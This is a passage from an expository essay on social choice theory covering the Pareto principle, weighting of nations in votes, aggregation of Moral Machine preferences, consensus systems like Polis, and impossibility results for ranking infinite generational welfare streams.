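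Game forms handle the shirt example better, but they do not remove the conflict over the book. If Prude and Lewd each decide separately whether to read it, Prude will refuse and Lewd will accept, and both will like the result less than if Prude had read it. A defender of rights can now say that society need not rank this outcome above the alternative, but must not interfere with the two choices. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly held that people's rights settle some features of the world first, and that any social ranking applies only to what is left. This position implies that an outcome can be legitimate even when everyone would prefer another.

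### Must fairness make everyone worse off?

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw the opposite lesson from conflicts like Sen's and defend welfarism, the view that we should judge policies only by how much utility each person has. A welfarist need not just add utilities up and may give extra weight to the worst off, but may not count anything else, such as whether people got what they deserved. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2004) restates a theorem they published in 2001. If a standard counts anything besides utilities, and small changes in the amount of some good have only small effects on its scores, it must sometimes rank one policy above another that everyone prefers.

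Suppose ten people would each have a utility of 6 under either of two systems of criminal justice, but punishments fit the crime only in the first. An official adds up the utilities and gives one extra point for fitting punishments, so the first system scores 61 and the second 60. Now suppose the second system is slightly cheaper, and the saving is worth 0.05 to each person. All ten people now prefer the second system, but it scores 60.5 and so still ranks below the first. The same conflict can arise under any standard that gives different scores to two policies with the same utility for everyone. If the lower-scoring policy also gave everyone a benefit too small to close the gap, everyone would prefer it, but it would still score lower.

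Chang answers that a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and give it priority. Fairness is about when some people may gain at others' expense, so it is not at issue when everyone prefers the same option. On this view, the official should favour fitting punishments when the utilities are equal, but drop that preference if everyone would gain from doing so, even by 0.0001 of a point. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not apply to this view, because a tiny benefit can reverse the ranking.

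However, giving the Pareto principle priority takes some care. Suppose we follow unanimous preferences where they exist, otherwise prefer a fair option to an unfair one, and compare equally fair options by their sums.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | 6 | yes |
| G | 6.1 | 6.1 | no |
| H | 9 | 5.9 | no |

G beats F because both people prefer it. F beats H because Bob prefers F and F is fair. H beats G because H's sum is larger, which completes a cycle. Chang constructs two standards that always give a complete and transitive ranking, but they have to violate other conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose, including the one about small changes.

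Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang objected in 2003 on different grounds. Social choice theorists usually define welfarism as also requiring the same formula in every society, whatever its members' preferences, and the theorem does not establish this without stronger assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell agree but consider this irrelevant, because the ideas of fairness they criticise already give weight to things other than utility within a single society.

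The theorem shows that a continuous standard cannot include both independent concerns about fairness and an unlimited Pareto principle. It does not establish which to give up. Kaplow and Shavell find it absurd to prefer a policy that is worse for everyone, and their view seems right in the case of the ten people if the utilities include everything that matters to those people. Their argument assumes that people understand how each policy would affect them. If people misunderstand the effects, a policy that everyone prefers may not be better for everyone.

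### When people agree by mistake

The two duellists from the first section both want to fight, and their case shows that agreement can be misleading. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) assigns each man a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for calling off the duel and −5 for losing, which is fatal. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At exactly 85%, his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, which is higher than the 0 he gets from calling off the duel.

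They cannot both be right, because their chances of winning must add up to 100%. The winner gets 1 and the loser −5, so if the men agreed on the odds, their expected utilities would add up to −4 and at least one of them would prefer to stay at home. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to endorse the duel, not that society should forbid it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement spurious when people reach the same preference for opposite reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group hopes and expects that the bridge will sweep away the country's traditional way of life. The other group wants to keep that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organisation willing to pay for the bridge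 could not learn from this unanimous support whether the bridge will do what either group hopes.

Differences in both beliefs and tastes also undermine Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums, which assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. If society averages the duellists' beliefs, it gives each man a 50% chance of winning. If it then adds up their utilities, the duel scores −4 and calling it off scores 0. Society therefore prefers no duel, although both men prefer to fight. It could follow their shared preference by adopting one man's beliefs and utilities in full, but that would ignore the other man's.

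Mongin proved in 1995 that this difficulty is general. Suppose all the individuals, and an observer judging on society's behalf, obey a version of expected utility theory in which people supply their own probabilities. If the individuals differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, the observer can satisfy the weak Pareto principle only by adopting either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and cannot satisfy the strong Pareto principle.

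Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by applying the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all the individuals are indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, with weights adding up to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the condition does not determine the weights, so society could give one person all the weight.

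*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) makes a less restrictive proposal. When two people trade tea for coffee because their tastes differ, neither has made a mistake, but when they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one probably has. Under the paper's criterion, a unanimous preference therefore counts only if some set of beliefs, if shared by everyone, would make the change worthwhile for each person. The trade of tea for coffee meets this condition, but the duel does not.

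Mongin goes further and rejects some unanimous preferences even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain to destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the old way of life gone enough to put up with easier lives for the poor, and the other wants easier lives for the poor enough to put up with losing the old way of life. Mongin thinks an observer should not endorse the bridge merely because both groups support it, since their reasons conflict. This seems too strict, because neither group has made a mistake and the supporters of many ordinary compromises like different parts of them.

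People can also agree about the probabilities and still mislead an observer, as another of Mongin's examples shows. In our numerical version, an urn contains 10% white balls and 90% black ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer wants to know whether they drew an even number of white balls (0 or 2). Both people say the chance is 10%. Anyone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%, so both must have drawn white, and the observer can be certain that the number was even. An observer who averaged their estimates would instead put the chance at 10%.

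*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same problem for Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, which would require society to follow an agreement that exists only because each person lacks the other's information. In the urn example, the two people could correct the mistake by telling each other their estimates. The Pareto principle can also cause conflict when people agree about probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and proves that one version of the principle can conflict with respecting everybody's tastes even when they all share the same range.

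### Letting the better forecaster win

We could instead accept people's differing beliefs and look for plans that are Pareto optimal by each person's own estimate. Critch and Russell work out what this implies for anything that acts on behalf of several people, such as a company or a robot. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

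If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that first saw the cake and then maximised a weighted sum with fixed weights could not carry out the plan. With equal weights, it would cut the cake in half whatever its colour, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30.

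Critch and Russell prove that under a Pareto optimal plan, each person's weight must change as evidence comes in. The weight is the person's starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for cutting it in half. If people share beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

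Small differences in forecasting skill can add up. If Alice gives each of ten events a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.4, and all ten happen, her weight rises to about 58 times his. Bob's needs have not changed, but the robot now gives them almost no weight. He agreed to this in advance because he expected to be the better forecaster. Critch and Russell hope that plans like this will make people, companies or even rival nations more willing to share control of an AI system, provided they stick to the agreement after the implicit bets are settled.

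The robot's plan fails the no-betting test for the same reason the duel does. Under any shared belief about the colour, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, so they cannot both be above 20. Losing the bet would matter more if the stake were medical care or a say in government rather than a cake. The designer of a shared system must therefore choose between satisfying the Pareto principle according to each person's own beliefs and protecting people from the consequences of being wrong.

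### Wanting only what seems possible

People may prefer what is worse for them for reasons other than mistaken beliefs. Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking even though stopping would be better, all things considered. A rule about what everyone prefers therefore differs from a rule about what makes everyone better off, although economists have often treated them as the same.

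The difference between what people prefer and what is good for them is especially troubling when deprivation has shaped their preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman who grew up where girls never went to school may sincerely prefer that her daughter stay at home, and the daughter may agree if she has never seen a girl go to school. If the rest of the family also agree, sending the girl to school is not a Pareto improvement for them.

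Sen found signs of such adaptation in reports about health. In a 1944 survey, after the Bengal famine, widowers often complained of poor health but widows hardly ever did. People in Kerala, which has some of the best health care and schooling in India, report more illness than people in states with much worse services. People with little education or medical care may not recognise an illness as something that treatment could change, so reporting less illness does not necessarily mean being healthier.

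Somebody still has to decide which preferences to discount, and adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances is not always a mistake. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess may have adjusted well, and it would be insulting to tell her that she does not really enjoy it. We could ask whether people would keep their preference after trying the alternative, but trying it may change what they want. Going to school, for example, changes more about a woman than how well informed she is. Chang points out that applying the Pareto principle to people's "true" preferences, instead of the ones they act on, could justify forbidding a trade that both sides want or imposing one that neither wants.

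## When cultures disagree, should people or groups be counted?

The rules so far have counted individual people, but many international bodies count countries instead, and this can reverse the result. Suppose three countries with 10, 10 and 100 inhabitants must make a joint choice between X and Y. X gets 6 votes in each small country and 20 in the large one. X wins by 2 to 1 if each country casts one vote for its majority's choice, but loses by 32 to 88 if we add up everyone's votes.

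Counting by country violates anonymity. If two of X's supporters in a small country swapped preferences with two of Y's supporters in the large one, X would still have 32 votes but would lose by 2 countries to 1. The result also depends on where the borders are. If the large country split into ten countries of 10 people, each with 2 votes for X and 8 for Y, X would lose by 10 countries to 2.

The main argument for counting countries is that the 20 people in the small ones could otherwise never win a vote against a united large country. As a persistent minority, they might reasonably refuse to join. But counting by country doesn't help minorities inside each country. Of X's 32 supporters, 20 live in the large country, and their votes don't change how its delegate votes.

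### Weights between equality and population

In 1946, as governments were setting up the United Nations, the British scientist Lionel Penrose looked for a way to give every citizen the same chance of affecting a decision. A citizen's vote affects the decision only if it tips their country's vote and their country's vote then tips the assembly's vote. According to *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012), if everyone votes as if by tossing a coin, one voter's chance of tipping the vote in a country of n voters is about √(2/(πn)). This chance is about 25% in a country of 10 voters and 8% in a country of 100.

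A voter in the large country therefore has about a third as much influence at home as a voter in a small one, not a tenth. To make up for this, the large country needs about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much power in the assembly. Penrose's rule makes each country's power proportional to the square root of its population.

A country's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. If the three delegates had 10, 3.2 and 3.2 votes, the large country would outvote the other two together and decide everything. We can get much closer to Penrose's aim by requiring any change to have the support of the large country and at least one small one. Three combinations of countries can then pass a proposal. The large country is essential to all three, and each small country is essential to one, so they have 60%, 20% and 20% of the power. Under Penrose's rule, they would have 61%, 19%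 and 19%. But this arrangement favours the status quo. If X is already in place, the small countries can together block a change to Y, and if Y is in place, the large country can block a change to X.

The square root rule also depends on people voting independently. Kurz and colleagues study decisions along a line, such as the level of a tax, with each delegate representing their country's median voter. If voters' opinions are independent, the median of a large country usually falls close to the middle of the whole range, where decisions are made. The large country's delegate therefore has an advantage, and weights proportional to population would give its citizens too much influence. If opinions instead shift together within each country, the medians of large countries vary about as much as those of small ones, and this advantage disappears. Equal influence then requires power proportional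 to population, so if cultures differ as blocs, achieving Penrose's goal means giving large ones more power than his square root rule does.

The European Parliament uses a looser compromise called degressive proportionality, under which larger states get more seats, but fewer per inhabitant. A European Council (2023) decision sets a minimum of 6 seats and a maximum of 96 per state. Malta has one member for roughly 90,000 people and Germany one for roughly 870,000. The system gives up equal votes so that even the smallest state can send members from several parties.

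A country's representatives can also split their votes, so its minorities may be represented. Suppose our three countries have 3, 3 and 10 seats, and each divides its seats between X and Y as nearly as possible in proportion to its people's votes. X gets 2 seats from each country and loses 6 to 10, with 37.5% of the seats compared with 27% of the individual votes.

The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote, counts both states and people. Most decisions need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. In our example neither option would pass, because the two countries that favour X contain only a sixth of the people, and only one country in three favours Y. Population counts for less in the Senate of Canada, the Assembly of the African Union and the European Central Bank's Governing Council, where, according to *On the Democratic Weights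 of Nations*, voting weights grow more slowly than the square root of population or do not grow at all.

### What people choose when they do not know their group

Poland's government pushed for Penrose's rule in 2007, and nine scholars wrote an open letter, signed by 38 others, urging the EU to adopt it. To find out what people prefer, Weber (2014), in *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, ran an experiment with 223 people, mostly students, in Amsterdam. They chose between voting systems for an assembly with one delegate from each group. They saw diagrams of which combinations of groups could pass a proposal, but no explanation of any theory. In each set of systems, one followed Penrose's rule, another made power proportional to group size, and a third followed no principle.

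In one set, the groups had 19, 15, 3 and 3 members. Under the Penrose system, a proposal needed support from the largest group and any two others. Under the proportional system, it needed support from only the two largest groups, so the two groups of three had no influence.

Participants who did not know which group they would be in preferred the proportional systems. They chose Penrose's system over the proportional one an average of 2.2 times out of 6, even when a computer had assigned everyone's preferences independently, as Penrose assumed. They chose Penrose's system over the unprincipled one about half the time. Participants earned 12.50 euros if the decision matched their assigned preference, but all the systems gave them nearly the same chance of that in this version of the experiment, so money does not explain their preference for proportional systems.

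In another version, all members of a group shared the same preference. The proportional systems then gave people a better chance of getting their way (71% against 68% in the set just described), and participants again preferred them. Participants who knew which group they belonged to mostly chose the system that gave it more power. The published article, *Choosing the rules* (Weber, 2020), concludes that people behind the veil want larger groups to have more power than Penrose's rule gives them.

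The diagrams were hard to read, and 19 of the 54 people in the independent version said they had chosen more or less at random. The groups were also just colours on a screen, and people might care more about protecting small groups with their own languages or a history of being outvoted.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect moral preferences from many cultures is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and every option kills someone. A session had 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. The potential victims were passengers or pedestrians of 20 kinds, including pregnant women, doctors, athletes and dogs. The pedestrians might be crossing legally or illegally.

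In a 2018 article in *Nature*, the team reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They sorted countries into three clusters: a Western one with North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one of mostly Latin American countries. The preference for saving the young over the old was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.

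The website was meant to study how people judge such cases, but in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using its data to make decisions. They used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to estimate 23 weights for each person, such as how much it matters to them that a victim is a child or is crossing illegally. They then averaged everyone's weights. A car facing a dilemma would use the average to score each outcome and choose the highest-scoring one, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

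The averaged model usually gave the same answer as a Borda vote among the individual models, 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that the average is a good shortcut for that vote, but not that the vote is fair or that the individual models are accurate. Each person answered only about 14 questions. In simulations, models based on 30 answers led to the right winner 84% of the time, compared with 92% for models based on 100.

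Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that once the averaged model has replaced the individual ones, Borda and many other common voting rules all accept the same winner. The rules agree because, in the averaged model, people differ only by random variation around a shared set of weights, which leaves no opposing blocs for the rules to treat differently. The averaging has already settled how much influence each bloc has. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make the general point that letting people vote on a machine's ethics does not avoid moral choices.

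### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculate how often a minority gets its preferred outcome under averaging. Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about saving the young. The average gives a weight of 0.7 to the number of lives and 0.3 to youth. If we draw each set of weights as an arrow, the two groups' arrows are at right angles, and the average points 23 degrees from the majority's arrow and 67 degrees from the minority's.

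If every kind of case is equally common, the average matches the minority's preference in 23/90 (26%) of the cases where the groups disagree, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population. This shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. If they agree on only one case in six, the minority wins about 13% of disputes, and if they are completely opposed, it wins none. Averaging is still better for the minority than a separate majority vote on each case, where it would lose every dispute.

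The majority can take away even this by answering strategically. In the model, every set of weights has the same overall size, so nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more about everything, but people can still exaggerate in a particular direction. In our example, members of the majority could pretend to want to save the old by reporting a weight of 0.90 on the number of lives and −0.43 on youth. Their answers would cancel the minority's on youth, since 0.7 × 0.43 is 0.3. The average would then put weight only on the number of lives, and the majority would win every dispute.

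The minority could not do better by changing its own answers. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority gets exactly the outcome it wants in any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report alone. There may be no equilibrium if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. Visitors to a website would rarely know enough about other people's answers to change their own strategically, but an organised campaign might if the answers controlled real cars.

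Other ways of combining the weights have different faults. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one person chosen at random gives the minority a 30% chance of deciding and removes the incentive to lie, but people may not want a random stranger's views to decide who lives.

We could also keep track of past decisions, so that a group with 30% of the voters gets its way about 30% of the time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests five such rules on the Moral Machine data, treating a model of each country's preferences as one voter. In 84% of cases, approval voting among the countries, in which the option with the most approvals wins, gave the same decision as a single model trained on everyone's answers. The proportional rules agreed with either of these methods less often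 than the two agreed with each other. In this test, making the rule proportional changed more decisions than counting countries instead of pooling individuals.

### Do cultures answer the same question?

All these methods assume that people in different cultures are judging the same options, but a questionnaire can leave out the option that some of them want. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving concluded that a car must not choose between victims by age or sex. Visitors to the Moral Machine who agreed could not say so, and if they ignored age when choosing, the model would record only that age did not matter to them, not that they objected to anyone considering it. Feffer points out in a summary of the paper that a real car might also have options that the website left out, such as warning the pedestrians.

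People may use rating scales differently too. Suppose people in one country use every number from 0 to 10, while people in another care just as much but rarely go below 4 or above 6. Adding up ratings would give each person in the first country about five times as much influence. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range, as relative utilitarianism does, would correct this but ignore real differences in how much is at stake for each person.

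Ranking answers avoids the problem of comparing people's rating scales, but people may still have different concepts in mind. If people in one culture understand respect as deference to elders and people in another understand it as treating everyone alike, they are judging different things when they rank answers from most to least respectful, even if the question is translated accurately. Some comparison may still be possible, since people who disagree about what respect means may agree that a particular insult is disrespectful. These differences are a reason to ask about concrete cases and to let people reject the options offered.

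People disagree within cultures as well as between them, so letting each culture reach its own view and then giving it one vote may not be safer than counting individuals. In the 2026 conference paper *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate a language model's answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because a difference of one point on the five-point scale was enough, and three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

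A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For ratings of toxicity, it was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Groups also differed from each other, and men, for example, rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But a rater's gender or politics would still be a poor predictor of how they would rate a particular answer.

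These results combine the two countries, so they do not show whether Americans differ more from Germans than from one another. The paper also cites a larger 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. That finding does not show how much of the variation among people comes from nationality.

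*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* reports that grouping the Moral Machine's respondents by country made models of their preferences more accurate. But a country's average can improve predictions even if most of the disagreement is among its own citizens, so this is a weak reason to give the country a single vote. A single vote would override minorities within each culture, as majority voting does everywhere, and whoever spoke for the culture would gain the influence that its dissenters lost.

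### Requiring agreement across groups

Some recent systems look for options that have support in every group, and two of them define the groups by how people vote instead of by nationality. One is Polis, an online discussion platform best known for its use in Taiwan. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then gives each statement a score for "group-informed consensus".

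Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with the statement, then multiplies these chances together to get the score. The estimate for a group is the number who agreed plus 1, divided by the number who voted plus 2. If only two members have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1, which prevents a statement from scoring highly because of a few early votes. The adjustment hardly matters in large groups, so the table below leaves it out.

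| Statement | Agree in the group of 900 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 | 10% |
| K | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |
| L | 80% | 50% | 77% | 0.40 | 50% |

J has the most supporters, but Polis would rank L first. The product ignores the sizes of the groups, so the 100 people count for as much as the 900. The formula is the same as Nash's bargaining rule, with groups in place of individuals. Multiplying gives each group something close to a veto, because a statement that almost nobody in one group accepts will score low whatever the others think.

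The rule favours statements that both groups accept over demands that only one side supports, even when those demands are justified. Suppose everyone in the smaller group says that the police mistreat them, but only 20% of the larger group believes it. That statement scores 0.20 and ranks below K, which 60% of each group can accept. A rule that protects minorities from the majority's proposals can therefore also keep their own complaints off the agenda. The rule also protects only the minorities that the software identifies. If the software put all 1,000 people in one group, J would come first.

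Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), uses a related method to decide which user-written corrections to show under posts. Its algorithm uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints. If the people who find a note helpful are mostly on one side, the algorithm attributes their support to the note's viewpoint. A note scores high for helpfulness only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. This makes it hard for one side to promote its own notes by voting together, but it can also keep an accurate correction hidden because one side dislikes it.

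In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a similar test for what AI systems tell people about controversial topics. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it. The best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". Stray rejects training a system never to change anyone's mind, because such a system would have to hide good arguments.

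If the percentages in the table were approval of three answers, this rule would choose K. It resembles maximin, with groups in place of individuals. However, requiring exactly equal approval can rule out an answer that more people on both sides approve of. If 60% of each side approved of one answer, and 61% of one side and 80% of the other approved of a second, strict equality would favour the first. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which would favour the second.

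Someone must still decide which groups count as sides. If people who deny that smoking causes cancer count as a side in a debate about tobacco, a neutral answer has to satisfy as large a share of them as of everyone else. Stray accepts that the rule will not always give an ideal result and defends it as a democratic default for when we have no more specific knowledge. We have such knowledge about smoking, but there may be none to settle a dispute between cultures about what children owe their parents.

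## Can every generation be given equal weight?

Unlike the people around the world who took part in the Moral Machine, people who will be alive in 2150 can't tell us what they want, although today's decisions will affect them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2015) describes a "presentist bias" in elections, which reflect only the preferences of people who already exist.

It is hard to predict what future people will want, partly because present choices shape their preferences. If a city floods a valley to make a reservoir, later residents may grow up loving the lake and never miss the meadows. If it leaves the valley alone, they may love the meadows and be glad nobody built a dam. Later residents would approve of whichever choice they grew up with, so the city cannot use their approval to decide.

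Some legislatures have appointed officials to speak for future people. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, but appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. The first, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh First Minister cancelled it, citing its cost and its harm to the environment. This is weak evidence of her influence, because he might have cancelled it anyway. There is stronger evidence that these officials depend on living politicians, who can abolish or downgrade their posts.

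### Different choices, different people

Present choices also affect who will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a country choosing whether to conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up would make people richer for two centuries and much poorer after that. But the policy would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. As long as the poorer people's lives are worth living, they cannot say the policy made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

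If we compare the policies person by person, using up the resources looks like a Pareto improvement, because it benefits people now and makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. Tännsjö concludes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* that if we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, we can leave them out of our votes without violating the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. But this defence of elections doesn't help explain what is wrong with using up the resources.

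Majority voting would have problems even if we knew what every generation wanted. Later generations could outvote the present one on everything, including how much it should sacrifice for them. And if there is no last generation, there may be no majority. For example, if all the odd-numbered generations prefer one policy and all the even-numbered ones prefer another, each policy has infinitely many supporters.

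Economists avoid these problems by describing each policy as a stream of wellbeing, with one number for each generation, whoever its members turn out to be. We can then compare the eighth generation under one policy with the eighth under another, even if they have no members in common. Under the strong Pareto principle, one stream is better than another if at least one generation has a higher number and none has a lower one. In this form, the principle is a judgment that things go better when a generation is better off, even if different people belong to it, and no longer a claim about what anyone prefers.

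The numbers must also mean the same in every generation, which requires interpersonal comparisons. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) also simplifies by assuming a constant population and ignoring inequality within a generation. Asheim and Zuber argue that we cannot evaluate climate policy with a fixed population, because the policy affects how many people there will be.

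### Why equal treatment and the Pareto principle conflict

The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving less weight to later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". Theorists usually express equal treatment of generations as a form of anonymity, in which a stream of wellbeing stays equally good if two generations swap their levels. Repeated swaps can rearrange the levels of any finite number of generations.

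With a finite number of generations, ranking streams of well-being by their sum satisfies both equal treatment and strong Pareto. With infinitely many, the streams 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … both add up to infinity, although every generation is better off in the second, so we need another way to rank them.

Diamond (1965) published the first impossibility theorem on this problem in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* and credited it to the economist Menahem Yaari. The theorem is that no complete and transitive ranking of infinite streams satisfies strong Pareto, equal treatment and continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in wellbeing cannot suddenly reverse the ranking.

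Adding up gains violates continuity. Suppose the first generation can give up 1 point so that every later generation gains a thousandth of a point. After 1,001 later generations, the total gain is larger than the sacrifice, so the sacrifice seems worthwhile. The same is true for any positive gain, however small, once enough generations are counted. But if later generations gain nothing, strong Pareto rejects the sacrifice, so the verdict changes abruptly when the gain reaches zero.

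We might therefore drop continuity, a technical condition that depends on how we measure the distance between streams. But dropping it is not enough if we still want to give each stream a welfare score, with higher scores for better streams. Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no such scoring satisfies both strong Pareto and equal treatment, even if each generation's wellbeing can only be 0 or 1.

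Their proof first gives each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, which is possible because we can put all the fractions in a numbered list. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, we can form a stream that gives 1 to the generations with fractions below the cut-off and 0 to the others. We then raise one more generation from 0 to 1. Strong Pareto requires the new stream to have a higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores.

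Now consider a higher cut-off, which puts infinitely many more generations at 1. In the improved stream for the lower cut-off, we can swap two generations' levels so that the extra 1 goes to one of these generations. By equal treatment, the score stays the same. The basic stream for the higher cut-off has every 1 in this swapped stream and more, so its score must be higher. The gap for the higher cut-off therefore lies entirely above the gap for the lower one.

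Each cut-off therefore has its own gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap. Since each gap contains at least one fraction, there must be at least as many fractions as cut-offs. But any real number between 0 and 1 can be a cut-off, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more of these than there are fractions. So the scores cannot exist. This also proves Diamond's theorem, because any complete ranking that is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto can be turned into scores.

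### A ranking that nobody can describe

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that suitable rankings exist if we require neither continuity nor scores. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the argument. We begin with the comparisons that the two principles require. One stream is better than another if, after we rearrange a finite number of its generations, it is at least as good for every generation and better for some. This leaves many pairs of streams unranked, but a general theorem guarantees that we can rank the rest without contradicting the comparisons we already have.

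The theorem does not show how to fill them in. It relies on the axiom of choice, the assumption that we can pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. Zame and Lauwers independently proved that Svensson's result requires some axiom of this kind, and that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies both principles.

The proof in Lauwers (2009), *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, uses endless lists of dates at which good and bad times alternate. For example, the list 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on gives two streams. In the first, generations 10–19, 30–39, 50–59 and so on have good times and everyone else has bad times. In the second, generations 20–29, 40–49, 60–69 and so on have the good times instead. A complete ranking must determine whether the second stream is better than the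 first.

Suppose the answer is yes. If we strike 10 from the list, the new first stream is the old second one, and the new second stream is the old first one without its first ten good generations. The new second stream is therefore worse than the new first one, and the answer changes to no. Lauwers shows that if the answer is no, striking out other dates will change it to yes. The ranking would therefore sort all endless lists of dates into two classes, so that every list in either class contains an endless list in the other. Logicians had already shown that proving such a sorting exists requires an axiom like the axiom of choice.

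Lauwers repeats a comparison by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who likened proofs of this kind to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is. In this case, we also know that nobody can ever construct the ranking that the proof shows to exist.

In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some rankings of this kind put one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame had wrongly claimed that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs as equally good. Zame's other results stand. A government still cannot follow a ranking that nobody can state, so it has to give up completeness, some equality between generations or some sensitivity to their gains.

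### Leaving some streams unranked

Suppose the present generation can choose among three plans whose effects last forever. Under Keep, every generation has a wellbeing of 5. Under Save, the first generation has 3 and every later one has 6. Under Spend, the first has 8 and every later one has 4.

Overtaking criteria compare running totals. In one version, a stream is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower. Save's total passes Keep's at the fourth generation, by 21 points to 20, and stays higher. Keep's total passes Spend's at the fifth, by 25 to 24. The criterion therefore ranks Save first and Spend last. It satisfies strong Pareto, and it counts a stream as equally good if any two generations swap levels.

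However, the criterion is incomplete. The running totals of the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, …, while those of 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …. The lead changes with every generation, so the criterion cannot rank these two streams.

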